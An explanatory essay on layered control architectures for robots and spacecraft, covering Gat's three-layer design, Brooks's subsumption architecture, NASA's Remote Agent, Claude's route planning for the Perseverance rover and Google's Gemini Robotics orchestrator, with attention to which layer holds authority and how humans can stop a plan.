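# Layered control architectures for AI systems: what a language model governs and what it does not

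## Control layers, authority and where a language model can sit

A layered control architecture divides a machine's decisions among components that run at different speeds. In a typical robot, one component picks a goal or a sequence of steps, and another turns the current step into movement. Some robots also have a component that can block a movement likely to cause a collision. Engineers have built aircraft, spacecraft and robots this way for decades. In recent years they have also been able to use language models, which are neural networks that have learned to predict text. Many of these models also take images as input, and general-purpose ones underlie Claude, GPT and Gemini.

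Most of the vocabulary is older than language models. A planner chooses goals, subgoals or a sequence of steps. An executor turns a chosen step into concrete actions. A controller is any component that maps observations to actions, and a low-level controller does this many times a second. An interface between two layers is the set of commands that one may send to the other and the reports it gets back.

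### What a slow loop costs

In *Hierarchical Control*, a section of their AI textbook, Poole and Mackworth criticize the simplest way to put a reasoner in charge of a robot, which is to place it between the sensors and the motors. In this design, a perception system turns camera input into a description of the world, and the reasoner turns that description into motor commands. They call this a bad architecture because it is too slow. They argue that one loop cannot handle both deliberation about distant goals and the quick reactions that keep a robot from hitting furniture.

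The distance a robot covers between decisions is its speed multiplied by the time each decision takes. At 1 metre a second, a robot travels 5 metres between decisions if its planner takes 5 seconds, but only 1 centimetre if its control loop runs at 100 hertz (100 times a second). With the 5-second planner, the robot would have to slow to 2 millimetres a second to travel only 1 centimetre between decisions.

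Control rate alone can be misleading because it doesn't measure delay. A system that overlaps its computations might issue 100 commands a second, each based on a camera image 5 seconds old. A robot moving at 1 metre per second would have travelled 5 metres since that image was taken. Both rate and delay matter, but delay is usually the worse problem for a large language model.

Whether a planner is too slow also depends on how quickly its surroundings change. Gat (1998) points out in *On Three-Layer Architectures* that a planner could sit directly in the control loop if the world changed slowly enough or the planner ran fast enough. Gat thought nobody could build such a planner for realistic environments. That observation was about the planners of the 1990s, and faster models could make it out of date.

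### Four kinds of authority

Dividing a robot's control system into layers raises the question of which layer has authority, the power to settle a decision. Authority can be divided into four powers: to propose, choose, veto and execute.

Suppose someone asks a household robot to fetch a cup. A language model uses the camera image to propose two candidates, a mug on the drying rack and a glass on the table. A planner compares the two routes and chooses the mug. On the way, the arm's next movement would pass through the space where a child is standing, so a separate check vetoes it. Throughout, a low-level controller executes the robot's movements by setting the motors in the wheels and fingers hundreds of times a second.

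Even execution includes decisions that no higher layer reviews, such as how hard to squeeze the mug. A veto gives less control than it seems to, because the robot still has to do something after the check blocks the arm. If the check can only reject motions, the robot stands still until the planner sends another one, so the planner remains in charge. If the check can substitute its own motion, as a Simplex-type safety layer does when it hands over to a backup controller, it has taken over part of choosing as well. Authority also shifts when the planner is late, because the lower layer's default behavior determines what the robot does until a new command arrives.

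### Three older answers

Until the mid-1980s, most AI researchers divided a mobile robot's control system into three parts. A sensing system turned sonar or camera readings into a world model, a planner used the model and a goal to produce a plan, and an execution system carried out the plan. Information flowed one way, from sensors to motors. This scheme is known as sense-plan-act. In its basic form, the planner both proposes and chooses what to do, the execution system follows the plan much as a computer runs a program, and no component can veto the plan.

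Gat describes two ways in which carrying out a plan made in advance can fail. The world may change while the planner is still working, so that the plan is wrong by the time it is ready. Or a step may have an unexpected result, so that later steps run in circumstances they weren't designed for. If someone has moved the mug, the gripper closes on air and the robot continues to the sofa without it. Roboticists called this "running researcher syndrome", because the person who could veto the robot's actions had to chase it to press its emergency stop.

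Rodney Brooks at MIT proposed the best-known alternative in *A Robust Layered Control System for a Mobile Robot* (1986), which divided the robot's control system by behaviour instead of by function. Level 0 avoids contact with objects, level 1 wanders without hitting things, level 2 heads for distant places that look reachable, and level 3 builds a map and plans routes. The levels continue up to level 7, where the robot would reason about how objects behave and change its plans accordingly. The builder debugs level 0 thoroughly and never alters it again, then adds level 1 on top, and so on.

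In the design Brooks called the subsumption architecture, each layer is a network of very simple machines that send one another messages over "wires", with no shared memory. One obstacle-avoidance module treats each point the sonar detects as the source of a repulsive force that falls off with the square of the distance. It adds these forces to a pull in the desired direction and steers along the sum. A higher layer takes control by replacing the messages on a lower layer's wires with its own.

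Authority in such a robot depends on how the layers are wired together. Several layers pursue their goals at the same time, and the pattern of suppression between them determines which result reaches the motors. No component inside a layer is in charge, and no central planner picks a goal in advance. This design also solves the 5-metre problem with almost no extra mechanism. A higher layer can interfere only by actively sending a signal, so when it is late, the lower layers keep producing sensible behaviour, though at a lower level of competence.

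Subsumption robots were fast and good at avoiding collisions, but their abilities seem to have plateaued. Herbert, the most capable of them, was built to find and collect soda cans in an office, and Gat knew of no record of it ever completing a whole retrieval flawlessly. Gat had designed a rival architecture and so was not a neutral judge, but Hartley and Pipitone also reported problems after trying the method in 1991. Upper layers interfered so much with the internals of lower ones that a small change at the bottom meant redesigning the whole controller. They also found that the lower layer sometimes ought to override the upper one. Brooks's mechanism gives priority to the upper layer, which is a problem if the lower layer is the one that avoids collisions.

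Tooth, a small robot finished in 1989, searched for styrofoam coffee cups, picked them up and took them to a light bulb that served as a beacon. Its higher layers sent input or advice to the lower ones instead of overwriting their results, and it ran dozens of trials without failing. But it could do only that one errand, and someone had to rewrite the program to give it another.

The three-layer architecture came out of attempts to fix this. Gat credits James Firby's 1989 thesis with the earliest description, and at least three groups then built similar systems more or less independently. Gat calls the layers the controller, the sequencer and the deliberator.

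The controller runs short feedback loops, such as following a wall. Each pass must finish within a small, fixed time. The loops should keep almost no memory, and they must be able to detect their own failures, since no loop on a real robot is completely reliable. The sequencer selects which of these behaviours should run and with what settings, and it responds when one of them reports a failure. It may store information about the past but must not search through possible futures, because searching takes too long. The deliberator handles planning and any other slow computation. The controller may switch behaviours several times before the deliberator returns an answer.

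Gat stops at three layers because, he argues, robot algorithms fall into three groups: those that store nothing, those that store information about the past and those that predict the future. Stored information can become inaccurate, so a component that acts within milliseconds should depend on as little of it as possible.

The diagrams of 3T and ATLANTIS look nearly the same, with a planner at the top, but the two systems put different layers in control. In 3T, which grew from Firby's work, the deliberator writes plans and the sequencer carries them out. In Gat's own ATLANTIS, the sequencer is in control and calls the deliberator when needed. A third framework, RCS, is stricter than either. Kaminka's lecture slides on hybrid control describe it as a hierarchy in which commands pass downward and the top node drives execution.

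Alfred, a cylindrical robot a foot across, shows how the layers work together. At a 1993 contest it had to work out where it was in a maze, visit the places where a coffeepot might be and deliver the coffee. It was the only entrant to finish, though it could not recognise a coffeepot and someone had to tell it when one was near. The controller ran a safety routine at all times, which slowed the robot near obstacles and stopped it when one was very close, whatever the sequencer commanded. When an obstacle lay dead ahead, the controller had no basis for choosing left or right, so the sequencer chose. The deliberator matched the turns Alfred had made against a map and searched exhaustively for routes. One person wrote all the contest code in three days. Gat finds the design attractive because the deliberator could be trivial, since good lower layers let a simple planner do useful work. GMV's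 *European Robotic Goal-Oriented Autonomous Controller (ERGO)* reports that most autonomous space systems in European and NASA studies adopted the same layered pattern.

### Layers separated by time scale

Gat offered the three layers as a summary of what had worked, and control theorists have since tried to derive them. In *Towards a Theory of Control Architecture*, Matni, Ames and Doyle (2024) start from the problem of steering a physical system so that it meets a logical specification without ever leaving a safe region. They break this problem into subproblems that run at different rates. Decision making is the slowest and most flexible layer, and sets objectives such as which places to visit. Trajectory planning runs at a moderate rate. Feedback control is fast and rigid, and on robots it commonly runs at 1,000 hertz or more. Aircraft have long used a similar division, in which guidance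 computes a route and control moves the flaps and throttle to follow it. Guidance sends down a reference trajectory, control sends back a tracking error, and the two exchange little else.

One of the paper's theorems shows exactly why the lower layer has to be quicker. Let *h* be the robot's safety margin, for instance a measure of its distance from an obstacle, with *h* ≥ 0 counting as safe. The upper layer works with a simplified model of the robot and takes whatever velocity someone has asked for. It changes that velocity as little as possible, subject to the rule

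d*h*/d*t* ≥ −α*h*,

so that the closer the robot gets, the more slowly it may approach. The lower layer makes the real machine follow the corrected velocity, with an error that shrinks at least as fast as *e*^(−λ*t*). If λ > α, and the robot starts with enough margin, the real machine stays safe. "Enough" is proportional to the initial tracking error divided by (λ − α). The lower layer, then, must correct its errors faster than the upper layer lets the margin run down, and as the two rates approach each other the required starting margin grows without limit.

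This condition does not depend on where the requested velocity came from, so the request could come from a language model. The guarantee covers only hazards that someone has written into *h*, which are unlikely to include a mug of hot tea tilted over a laptop. The basic derivation also assumes an exact model of the machine and no noise. Matni and colleagues say the field still lacks quantitative tools for deciding how many layers a system should have or what information they should exchange.

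One experiment tested where to put the safety check, using a four-legged robot called ANYmal that had to place its feet on stepping stones. With the safety constraint in both the planning layer and the fast control layer, the robot missed no stones in 140 steps. There were 5 failures with the constraint only in the fast layer and 6 with it only in the planning layer. The difference between 5 and 6 is too small to favor either layer. The drop to zero is better evidence that a check in one layer does not make a check in the other redundant, though it comes from one robot on one task.

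The commands and reports that pass between layers matter as much as how fast the layers run. Poole and Mackworth treat everything below a layer as its "virtual body", which takes commands and returns simplified reports. In their example of a delivery robot, the top layer holds a list of named places. It sends the middle layer a pair of coordinates and a limit of 200 steps, and the middle layer reports whether the robot has arrived. The middle layer turns left when a whisker touches something and otherwise heads for the target. A person or a program could inspect every command the top layer sends to the middle layer.

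### System 2, System 1 and System 0

Robotics companies now often describe their layers with terms from psychology. Daniel Kahneman's 2011 account of human thinking contrasts a fast, automatic System 1 with a slow, deliberate System 2. In 2025, the humanoid robot company Figure borrowed both labels for *Helix*, a vision-language-action model (VLA) that takes camera images and an instruction and outputs robot motion. In 2026, Figure added a System 0 beneath them, described in *Introducing Helix 02*. The last column of the table applies the earlier arithmetic to each layer.

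| Layer | What it settles | Rate | Travel between commands at 1 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| System 2, a language model that takes images | The current goal, such as carrying the bowls to the counter | 7–9 Hz in the original Helix | 11–14 cm |
| System 1, a learned policy | Target positions for the joints | 200 Hz | 5 mm |
| System 0, a learned whole-body controller | Balance, contact and commands to the actuators | 1,000 Hz | 1 mm |

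A policy here is a trained mapping from observations to actions. System 1 never waits for System 2. In the original Helix, it reads the latest message from shared memory. Figure trained the pair with an artificial time lag so that System 1 would learn to act on slightly outdated goals.

That message is a vector, a list of numbers whose meaning the two networks learned jointly in training. Unlike the delivery robot's coordinates, the vector is hard for a safety check to read. A check can read "go to the kitchen, at most 200 steps" and reject it, but a check on Helix would have to act on the words that go in or the joint movements that come out. Figure showed Helix 02 emptying and reloading a dishwasher in a four-minute run of 61 actions, but did not give the number of attempts or a failure rate.

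A System 2 layer is not always a general-purpose language model. Helix 02 started from a pretrained vision-language model, whereas Helix 2.5, announced in September 2026, started from random weights and learned from Figure's own recordings of human behaviour, according to Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas* (2026). In 30 homes new to it, Helix 2.5 completed 56% of its household tasks, against 9% for an identical network without pretraining on those recordings. The comparison measures the value of the recordings, but not how much a language model would have added.

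### Where designers put the language model

Designers have put language models in five main places, which are fairly easy to tell apart using the four powers. The cup example applies to all five.

The most common arrangement puts the language model in the top layer. When a robot is asked to fetch a mug, the language model chooses the mug and the order of the steps, and a separate action model or controller moves the arm. The language model therefore has wide authority over what the robot does but almost none over how it moves. Google's Gemini Robotics is built this way.

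A language model can also work at every level, choosing a mug and then steering the gripper towards it. Researchers have tried this with Claude and GPT-6 Astra, and each model's measured delay limits how low a level it can usefully control.

When the model serves as a slow adviser, another system drives the robot, so the robot never has to wait for the model. The model occasionally produces comments, such as that the glass looks cracked or the floor ahead is wet. Some driverless cars use a language model in roughly this role. The model's authority depends on how the faster system uses its advice, which that system may ignore. The closest earlier design is the ATLANTIS architecture.

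When a language model acts as a proposer, it can suggest any plan, but a component called a verifier tests the plan against stated rules and decides whether it goes ahead. If the model suggests lifting a mug before opening the cupboard that contains it, the verifier rejects the plan and the model tries again. The model's mistakes then delay the task but are not carried out, provided that the rules cover them.

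The last placement reverses the usual arrangement. Another planner decides what to do, and the language model supplies the words, such as "I'm bringing the mug, the glass is cracked." In Meta's Cicero, which plays the negotiation game Diplomacy, a strategic planner chooses the moves and a language model writes the messages that go with them.

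## Spacecraft: Remote Agent in 1999 and Claude's Mars routes in 2025

A spacecraft cruising between planets suits a slow planner because little around it changes from hour to hour. In May 1999, NASA gave control of its Deep Space 1 probe to Remote Agent, software that needed 50 to 90 minutes to produce a plan. In December 2025, engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) had Claude, Anthropic's language model, plan two drives for the Perseverance rover on Mars.

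Neither planner controlled the machinery directly. Remote Agent sent commands to flight software that already pointed the Deep Space 1 probe and ran its engine, and Claude wrote a route for a rover with its own navigation software. The main difference is that a team of engineers and a simulator on Earth checked Claude's route before the rover followed it, whereas nobody reviewed Remote Agent's plan before the probe carried it out.

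### What each part of Remote Agent could order

Ground staff normally control a spacecraft with a long list of timed commands, but Remote Agent took goals instead. *Remote Agent Experiment* (Bernard, Dorais and colleagues, 2000) lists the two goals it flew with: spend an hour a day working out the probe's orbit, and run the ion engine for at most 12 hours.

The planner turned these goals into tasks. Working out the orbit required photographs of asteroids, so the planner queried the navigation software for suitable asteroids, scheduled the pictures and added a turn if the camera would be facing the wrong way. It searched for a schedule that followed every rule in its model of the spacecraft, such as a ban on taking pictures while the engine was firing. A finished plan had only 15 to 25 activities but 90 to 134 constraints, and the search used about a quarter of a 20-megahertz processor.

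The executive carried out the plan by breaking each task into commands, sending them one at a time to the flight software and checking whether they had worked. If a task failed beyond repair, the executive discarded the remaining steps, put the spacecraft into standby and requested a new plan. The executive was the sequencer in Gat's three-layer scheme, and engineers wrote its procedures in a language that Gat had described in 1996.

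The third part, Livingstone, diagnosed faults. It received a copy of every command from the executive, predicted what the sensors should read next and compared that with the actual readings. If the two differed, it searched for the most likely combination of broken parts that would explain the readings. When the executive requested a repair, Livingstone recommended the least demanding one it could find, such as resetting a device. Only the executive could issue the command to carry it out.

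Keeping repairs under central control made sense because a repair to one device could disrupt another. On Deep Space 1, the swivelling mounts of the engine and the solar panels shared one electronics board, so resetting the board to fix the engine would briefly leave the spacecraft unable to control its panels.

A test with the camera used all three parts. Engineers injected false readings that made the camera's power switch look stuck on. The executive tried Livingstone's repairs, but none worked. Livingstone then reported the switch as permanently stuck, the executive dropped the plan, and the planner produced a new one that left the camera on.

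### Who could overrule it

Ground staff could choose how much to delegate. They could send the executive a traditional list of commands, a complete plan from Earth or just goals, and they could edit the goals during the flight. To build confidence, the team had intended to begin with a 12-hour run that used a plan from Earth. But on 6 May a spacecraft fault unrelated to Remote Agent used up most of the available time, so the team went straight to a two-day run with planning on board.

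In that mode, people could not intervene between the generation of a plan and its execution, as Smith, Feather and Muscettola (2000) point out in *Challenges and Methods in Testing the Remote Agent Planner*. Staff could still stop Remote Agent with a single command from the ground, and the probe's own fault protection could do the same. All messages between Remote Agent and the rest of the spacecraft passed through a small program in the flight software, which would cut the connection and shut Remote Agent down when it received the command. Nayak, Bernard and colleagues (1999) say in *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* that this was important in convincing the project that controllers could easily take the spacecraft back.

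Fault protection was the backup in case Remote Agent was too slow. Engineers let Remote Agent try to fix faults first by making it slightly more sensitive to them than fault protection was. If a fault persisted, fault protection would terminate Remote Agent and deal with the problem itself. Fault protection responded to the condition of the spacecraft, so it would not have stopped a bad plan that had not yet caused a fault.

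The team also used a crude but effective way to overrule the planner, which was to choose what its sensors reported. In March 1999, the project ruled that Remote Agent must not switch the camera off, because it was worried about thermal effects. The team therefore left the simulated switch fault active for the entire two-day run, so that every attempt to turn off the camera would appear to fail.

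### The halt

The two-day run began on 17 May. Almost at once, the planner's search looked wrong because it was backtracking far more than it had in a ground test the day before, under what the team believed were identical conditions. The file of asteroid targets on the spacecraft turned out to differ from the copy on the ground, so the planner was solving a slightly different problem, for which it still found a correct plan.

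The simulated camera fault, the new plan and the asteroid pictures all went as expected, and the ion engine started. At about 7 a.m. on 18 May, the team realised that Remote Agent had not turned the engine off. Remote Agent transmitted a data packet for each significant event, which helped the team quickly narrow down the possible causes. The program was still running and had not abandoned the plan, but it had stopped carrying it out. The team sent low-level commands to the executive to gather more information, and then ended the run.

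By late afternoon they had found the cause. The executive ran several threads in parallel. Two of them should have taken turns running one piece of code, but the lock to enforce this was missing. If the wrong thread reached the code first, each thread waited for a signal from the other and neither could continue. This deadlock had never occurred on the ground, despite thousands of opportunities.

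Fault protection did not step in, probably because the spacecraft was healthy throughout and a running engine is not in itself a fault. People noticed the problem because they knew what should have happened next. Meanwhile, the engine kept following its last command, which did no harm because the spacecraft was on a long cruise and the next asteroid was two months away.

The spacecraft team had been least comfortable with the planner, which accounted for 233 of the 580 problem reports that developers and testers filed over two years. Testers ran 269 planner tests on each of six software releases. Late in the project, they also identified 25 moments when requesting a new plan would change the plan's structure, and tested 88 start times around them. They estimated from the results that the planner would fail to finish in time at about 0.5% of possible start times, or about 14 minutes over two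 days.

The planner then worked in flight, but the executive deadlocked. Bernard and colleagues explain that they had focused on testing the models of the spacecraft, and tested the underlying programs mostly as a side effect. They recommend using formal methods on those programs to check mathematically that the code cannot reach a forbidden state. Even thorough testing of a planner's decisions does not show that the software carrying them out is reliable.

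In about 10 hours overnight, the team designed and tested a six-hour run to cover what the first had missed, along with a patch for the deadlock. The project accepted the new run but declined to send the patch, which it considered insufficiently tested. Flying with a known bug that was unlikely to recur seemed safer than flying new code. The deadlock did not recur during the run on 21 May, but a message about the state of the engine was lost between the flight software and Remote Agent, so Remote Agent's record of the engine was wrong from then on. The error was harmless, and the run met its remaining objectives. The team never found out why the message was lost.

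The first run had met an estimated 70% of the experiment's objectives, and the second brought the total to 100%. Each objective was to demonstrate an ability, such as planning on board or recovering from a failed plan, so one success was enough to meet it. The equipment failures were all simulated, but the software had two real failures within a week. The experiment showed that an on-board planner could run a spacecraft, but provided little evidence of how reliably it would do so over a whole mission.

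### Claude's routes for Perseverance

Unlike Deep Space 1's surroundings, a Mars rover's change with every metre it drives, but its drivers are too far away to steer it in real time. In December 2025 a signal took about 20 minutes to cross the 362 million kilometres between Earth and Mars, according to Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*. On 10 December, Perseverance drove 246 metres in two and a half hours. At that pace it would have travelled about 65 metres in the roughly 40 minutes between photographing a hazard and receiving a command to stop.

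Human planners therefore work out each drive in advance as a chain of waypoints, usually no more than 100 metres apart. A waypoint is a fixed location where the rover starts following a new set of instructions. Claude, rather than human planners, wrote the waypoints for the drives of 8 and 10 December.

According to JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026), Claude used high-resolution images from a camera in Mars orbit and slope data from elevation models to identify bedrock, boulder fields and sand ripples, and then laid out a continuous path with waypoints. Engineers had already given Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, data and experience from years of driving the rover. Claude assembled the path from 10-metre segments and revised it over several passes. It wrote the commands in Rover Markup Language, a format NASA developed for an earlier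 pair of Mars rovers.

JPL then ran the commands through its "digital twin", a virtual replica of Perseverance, checking more than 500,000 variables to confirm that the commands would work with the flight software, predict the rover's positions and look for hazards along the way. JPL's engineers also reviewed the route themselves and made what Anthropic calls minor changes. In the one change Anthropic describes, they divided the route more precisely in a narrow corridor because images from the ground, which Claude had not seen, showed the sand ripples on both sides more clearly. Sand can trap a rover permanently, as it did Spirit in 2009.

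JPL says that Claude used the same images and data as human planners, and that the route came about "without the input of human route planners". Read literally, both statements conflict with Anthropic's account of the corridor, though JPL may have meant only the first draft of the route. Anthropic's account is more specific, and the company has little reason to invent a correction to its own model's work.

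Once the commands reached Mars, the rover's AutoNav software worked out the detailed path. According to JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Sets Off-World Record for Total Distance Driven* (2026), AutoNav photographs the ground while the rover is driving, builds a 3D map of hazards and plots a course from one waypoint to the next. JPL's *Visualizing Perseverance’s AI-Planned Drive on Mars*, an animation of the second drive, shows several possible local paths fanning out ahead of the moving rover. Perseverance drove 210 metres on 8 December and 246 metres on 10 December. A NASA map marks seven waypoints on the second route, and the rover's actual track runs very close to the planned one.

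JPL's engineers estimate that using Claude in this way would halve the time it takes to plan a route. Anthropic reports this estimate without giving the hours it is based on. The actual saving would depend on how long people spend checking each route.

### Who could stop a plan

| | Remote Agent | Claude and Perseverance |
|---|---|---|
| Proposes the plan | The on-board planner, from the ground staff's goals | Claude, on Earth |
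| Chooses the plan | The same planner | JPL's engineers, who can edit or reject it |
| Checks it before it runs | The planner's own rules | The digital twin and the engineers |
| Can intervene while it runs | The executive, fault protection and ground staff | AutoNav, within the stretch between waypoints |
| Executes it | The executive, through the flight software | The rover's on-board software |

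Remote Agent had far more authority than Claude. Its planner both proposed and chose plans, and people could only shut it down afterwards, whereas Claude only proposed routes. Reviewing those routes caused no delay on Mars, because the rover can't set off until a complete plan arrives. On Deep Space 1, reviewing every plan would have defeated Remote Agent's purpose, which was to run the spacecraft with less help from the ground.

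The corridor also suggests that a review is useful when the reviewers have information the planner lacked. Judging by Anthropic's account, the change at the sand ripples came from people who had better pictures than Claude did, not from the simulation of 500,000 variables. A simulator can catch a command that would fail on the terrain in its model, but it will probably miss a hazard that the model lacks.

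### What two drives can show

The two drives showed that a general-purpose language model could turn orbital images into a usable route and valid rover commands, but they are too few to show how often it would fail. They can't rule out even a 77% failure rate, because at that rate two drives in a row would still succeed about one time in 20. There is no reason to think the actual rate is anywhere near that high.

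Claude can't be given all the credit for the successes either, because the engineers had corrected the route and AutoNav could steer around some of the obstacles that a poor route would have led to. The engineers changed little of Claude's route, which is better evidence of how well it planned. A stronger test, which wouldn't require the rover to move, would be to have Claude and human planners independently draw routes over the same ground, then compare how many corrections each needed.

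Together the two drives covered 456 metres, about 1% of the 45.22 kilometres on Perseverance's odometer by 11 October 2026. NASA does not seem to have announced another drive planned by Claude, either earlier in 2026 or since that date. JPL's account of the distance record still describes planners on Earth as choosing the waypoints. Vandi Verma, JPL's chief engineer for robotic operations, wrote that the team was still exploring the use of generative AI to steer AutoNav (Verma (2026), in *Tracks Along the Longest Drive on Another World*).

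On-board planning of the kind Remote Agent pioneered is now routine on the same rover, Perseverance, where software with no language model has scheduled activities since 5 October 2023. Chien, Francis and Gaines (2026), in *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars*, explain that this On Board Planner adjusts the schedule to current conditions and to how long each activity really takes. Previously, the ground team fixed the times in advance. The change raised the rover's science productivity by more than 10%, according to Aerospace America's *First autonomous mission planning system to run on another planet boosted rover’s* (2026). On Board Planner can act without waiting for approval from Earth, which Claude could not, but it schedules activities, whereas Claude decided where to drive.

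## Gemini Robotics: a language model that directs a separate action model

Claude planned routes for a Mars rover that could already drive, and engineers could check the routes before it moved. A robot tidying a kitchen needs a new instruction every few seconds, usually with nobody there to review it. Since 2022, Google's robotics teams have worked on a design in which a language model selects the robot's next step and a separately trained model produces the movement.

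### SayCan's multiplication

Ahn, Brohan, Brown and colleagues described an early version, SayCan, in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (2022). Their robot had a fixed list of skills, each with a short description such as "pick up the sponge". The language model scored each description by how likely it was as the next step towards what the person had asked for. A separately trained model estimated the chance that the skill would succeed from the robot's current position. SayCan multiplied the two numbers:

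score of a skill = language model's score × chance of success now.

The robot ran the skill with the highest product, and SayCan then scored the list again for the next step.

Suppose someone spills juice and asks for help while the robot is in the hallway, with no sponge in reach. With invented numbers, the choice between three skills might look like this:

| Skill | Language model's score | Chance of success now | Product |
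|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the sponge | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Go to the kitchen counter | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| Pick up the newspaper | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.08 |

With the language model alone, the robot would have tried to grasp the sponge, and its gripper would have closed on air. Selecting by the product sends it to the counter instead. Once it is there, the chance of grasping the sponge might rise to 0.85, which would raise that skill's product to 0.51.

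The lower layer therefore affects which action the robot chooses as well as how it moves, and an estimate near zero all but rules an action out. The estimate covers only whether the robot can do something. Pouring water over a plugged-in toaster is easy, so it would get a high estimate, and only the language model's score would count against it. The method also depends on accurate estimates, because a skill whose estimates are too high gets chosen too often.

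### From a request to a movement

Google DeepMind dropped the fixed list in *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025). The planner, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 (ER stands for "embodied reasoning"), is an orchestrator, a language model that calls other models or tools and checks their results. One of its tools is a VLA, also called Gemini Robotics 1.5. The orchestrator sends the VLA instructions in ordinary sentences.

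In one of the paper's examples, a user asks the robot to pack a suitcase for a trip to London. With the user's permission, the orchestrator looks up the travel itinerary and a weather forecast, decides which clothes are suitable and writes a plan. One instruction in the plan is for the VLA to pack the rain jacket. The VLA breaks this into short tasks that take a few seconds each, such as taking the jacket out of the wardrobe. It can carry out each task directly, or first write a more detailed description of the movement, such as moving the gripper to the left, then act on it.

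Meanwhile the orchestrator uses the camera images to check whether the jacket is in the suitcase, and sends the next instruction once it is. If the jacket has slipped to the floor, either layer can respond. In a recorded run with the humanoid robot Apollo, a water bottle slipped out of the robot's right hand and landed near its left. The VLA's next written step was to pick up the bottle with the left hand, so the recovery did not depend on the orchestrator. When the VLA does not recover, the orchestrator can repeat the instruction or change the plan.

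In July 2026, Google released new versions of both models, ER 2 and a VLA called Gemini Robotics 2. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) explains that ER 2 can pass control of movement to any VLA, or to other software such as a robot's navigation system, if a developer has declared that VLA or software as a tool. ER 2 can also plan the next step while the robot carries out the current one, so the robot doesn't have to pause between steps to plan.

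The orchestrator proposes and chooses the steps, and it decides when each one is finished. The VLA determines how to reach, where to grip and often which hand to use. SayCan also used an estimate of whether each step would succeed, but Google does not describe the VLA sending such an estimate to the orchestrator.

That number would still be useful because success rates can differ widely between similar tasks. *Gemini Robotics 2* (Utomo, 2026), a software vendor's blog post that reproduces the values in Google's charts, reports that the new VLA succeeded in 92% of attempts to unscrew a light bulb but only 36% of attempts to screw one in, with the same hand on the same robot. Picking something up worked 76.3% of the time from a shelf and 45.7% from the floor. SayCan would have factored in these differences before the robot moved. ER 2 has to get this information from its training, its instructions,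 or observations of the robot's failures.

The VLA isn't always the bottom layer either. In *CLIFT* (2026), a smaller Gemini VLA that runs on the robot controls a Unitree G1 humanoid. It sets target angles for the arms and hands, a walking speed and a direction to face. A separate learned controller keeps the robot balanced and works out the commands for all the joints. The VLA therefore has fewer joints to manage, which probably helps, because Google DeepMind (2026) lists robots with many joints among the weak points of its on-device model. The VLA plans 1.6 seconds of movement at a time and replans only when that movement has finished. At 1 metre a second, the robot would walk 1.6 metres on a single plan, and during that time the balance controller could correct its posture but couldn't change where it was going.

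### How much the orchestrator contributes

Google DeepMind ran eight long tasks on two kinds of two-armed robot to measure the orchestrator's contribution. Some tasks need information from the web, such as the local recycling rules a robot has to find to sort rubbish correctly (Parada, 2025, *Gemini Robotics 1.5 brings AI agents into the physical world*). In another task, the robot has to memorise how a desk is arranged and later restore that arrangement. One task that involves putting blocks in a drawer has nine steps.

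The team tested the VLA alone, with Gemini 2.5 Flash (a general-purpose model) directing it, and with ER 1.5 directing it. The VLA's progress score was at most 44% alone and often close to 80% under ER 1.5. On the more complex tasks, it made nearly twice as much progress under ER 1.5 as under Flash.

These scores include partial credit, so 80% progress doesn't mean the robot finished 80% of its tasks. In one of the paper's simpler tests, a robot that picks up a cube but fails to get it into a bag still earns 0.3 out of 1. The VLA working alone was also at a disadvantage on the three tasks that required a web search, because the orchestrator does the searching. The gap between 44% and 80% therefore reflects both better planning and access to more information.

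Comparing the two orchestrators is fairer, because the VLA was the same under both. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* breaks their failures down by cause:

| Cause of failure | Under Gemini 2.5 Flash | Under ER 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| The orchestrator made a wrong plan or gave a wrong instruction | 25.5% | 9% |
| The system ended a step too early or too late | 6% | 4% |
| The VLA did not complete the step | 13% | 9% |
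| Total | 44.5% | 22% |

Failures fell by 22.5 percentage points, and better planning accounts for 16.5 of those points. The VLA's own failures also fell, from 13% to 9%, although the VLA was unchanged. This may be because clearer instructions are easier to carry out, but a 4-point difference could also be chance. With ER 1.5, bad plans and failed movements were equally common, so improving only one layer would leave many of the failures.

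For Gemini Robotics 2, Google added a test in which a person operated the robot remotely in place of the VLA. By Utomo's figures, ER 2 scored 74% when it directed a human operator, 60% with the real VLA and 42.9% with a VLA in simulation. Its predecessor, ER 1.6, scored 63.6%, 48.6% and 37.4%. If the human operators rarely made mistakes, most of the 26 points that ER 2 lost with them came from its own errors or from tasks that were impossible as set. These causes would then account for about two-thirds of the 40 points it lost with the real VLA. Utomo notes that a person can make sense of vague instructions that a VLA could not follow, so ER 2's true share of the loss may be larger.

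### Knowing when a step is done

The table's entries are labeled subtask failures. If each of the nine steps in the block task failed 22% of the time and the robot could not retry, it would complete only about 11% of its runs (0.78⁹ ≈ 0.11). Retrying can raise this rate a lot, but only if the orchestrator detects that a step has failed.

The model also has to notice in time. To test this in ER 1.5, Google DeepMind sampled recordings of real robots five times a second and simulated the model's delay. At each frame, the model's latest available answer counted as its judgement, even if it described an earlier moment. Models that took a long time to think did badly because their answers arrived out of date.

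ER 2 follows a continuous video feed. In one test, it had to sort each frame into one of five bands of task completion, from 0–20% to 80–100%. It chose the right band 57.4% of the time, compared with about 20% for random guessing. Utomo reports 46.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the best general-purpose model in the comparison, and 42.7% for ER 1.6. Many of ER 2's errors may have been off by only one band, which would matter less than mistaking a task that has barely begun for one that is almost finished.

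Recognising whether a step has succeeded matters more for retrying than estimating its progress. ER 2 judged success correctly in 82.4% of videos, only slightly more than Claude Opus 5's 81%. Each error would make the robot repeat a finished step or move on from an unfinished one. Google's robotics training seems to have helped a lot with estimating progress but very little with recognising success.

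ER 2 was better at pinpointing moments, such as when to stop pouring coffee. Hansen and Xu report 91.3% accuracy and an average error of 0.96 seconds. At 50 millilitres a second, that error is about 48 millilitres of coffee, which a large mug could absorb but an espresso cup might not. The VLA still has to handle this kind of fine timing.

### The ASIMOV benchmarks

ASIMOV is Google's series of tests for whether its robot models behave safely, and each version has moved closer to testing the orchestrator's actual job. The original version compared a model's decisions with "robot constitutions", which are written rules for situations in homes, hospitals and public places. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) describes the original version's main result as the fraction of decisions that comply with the rules.

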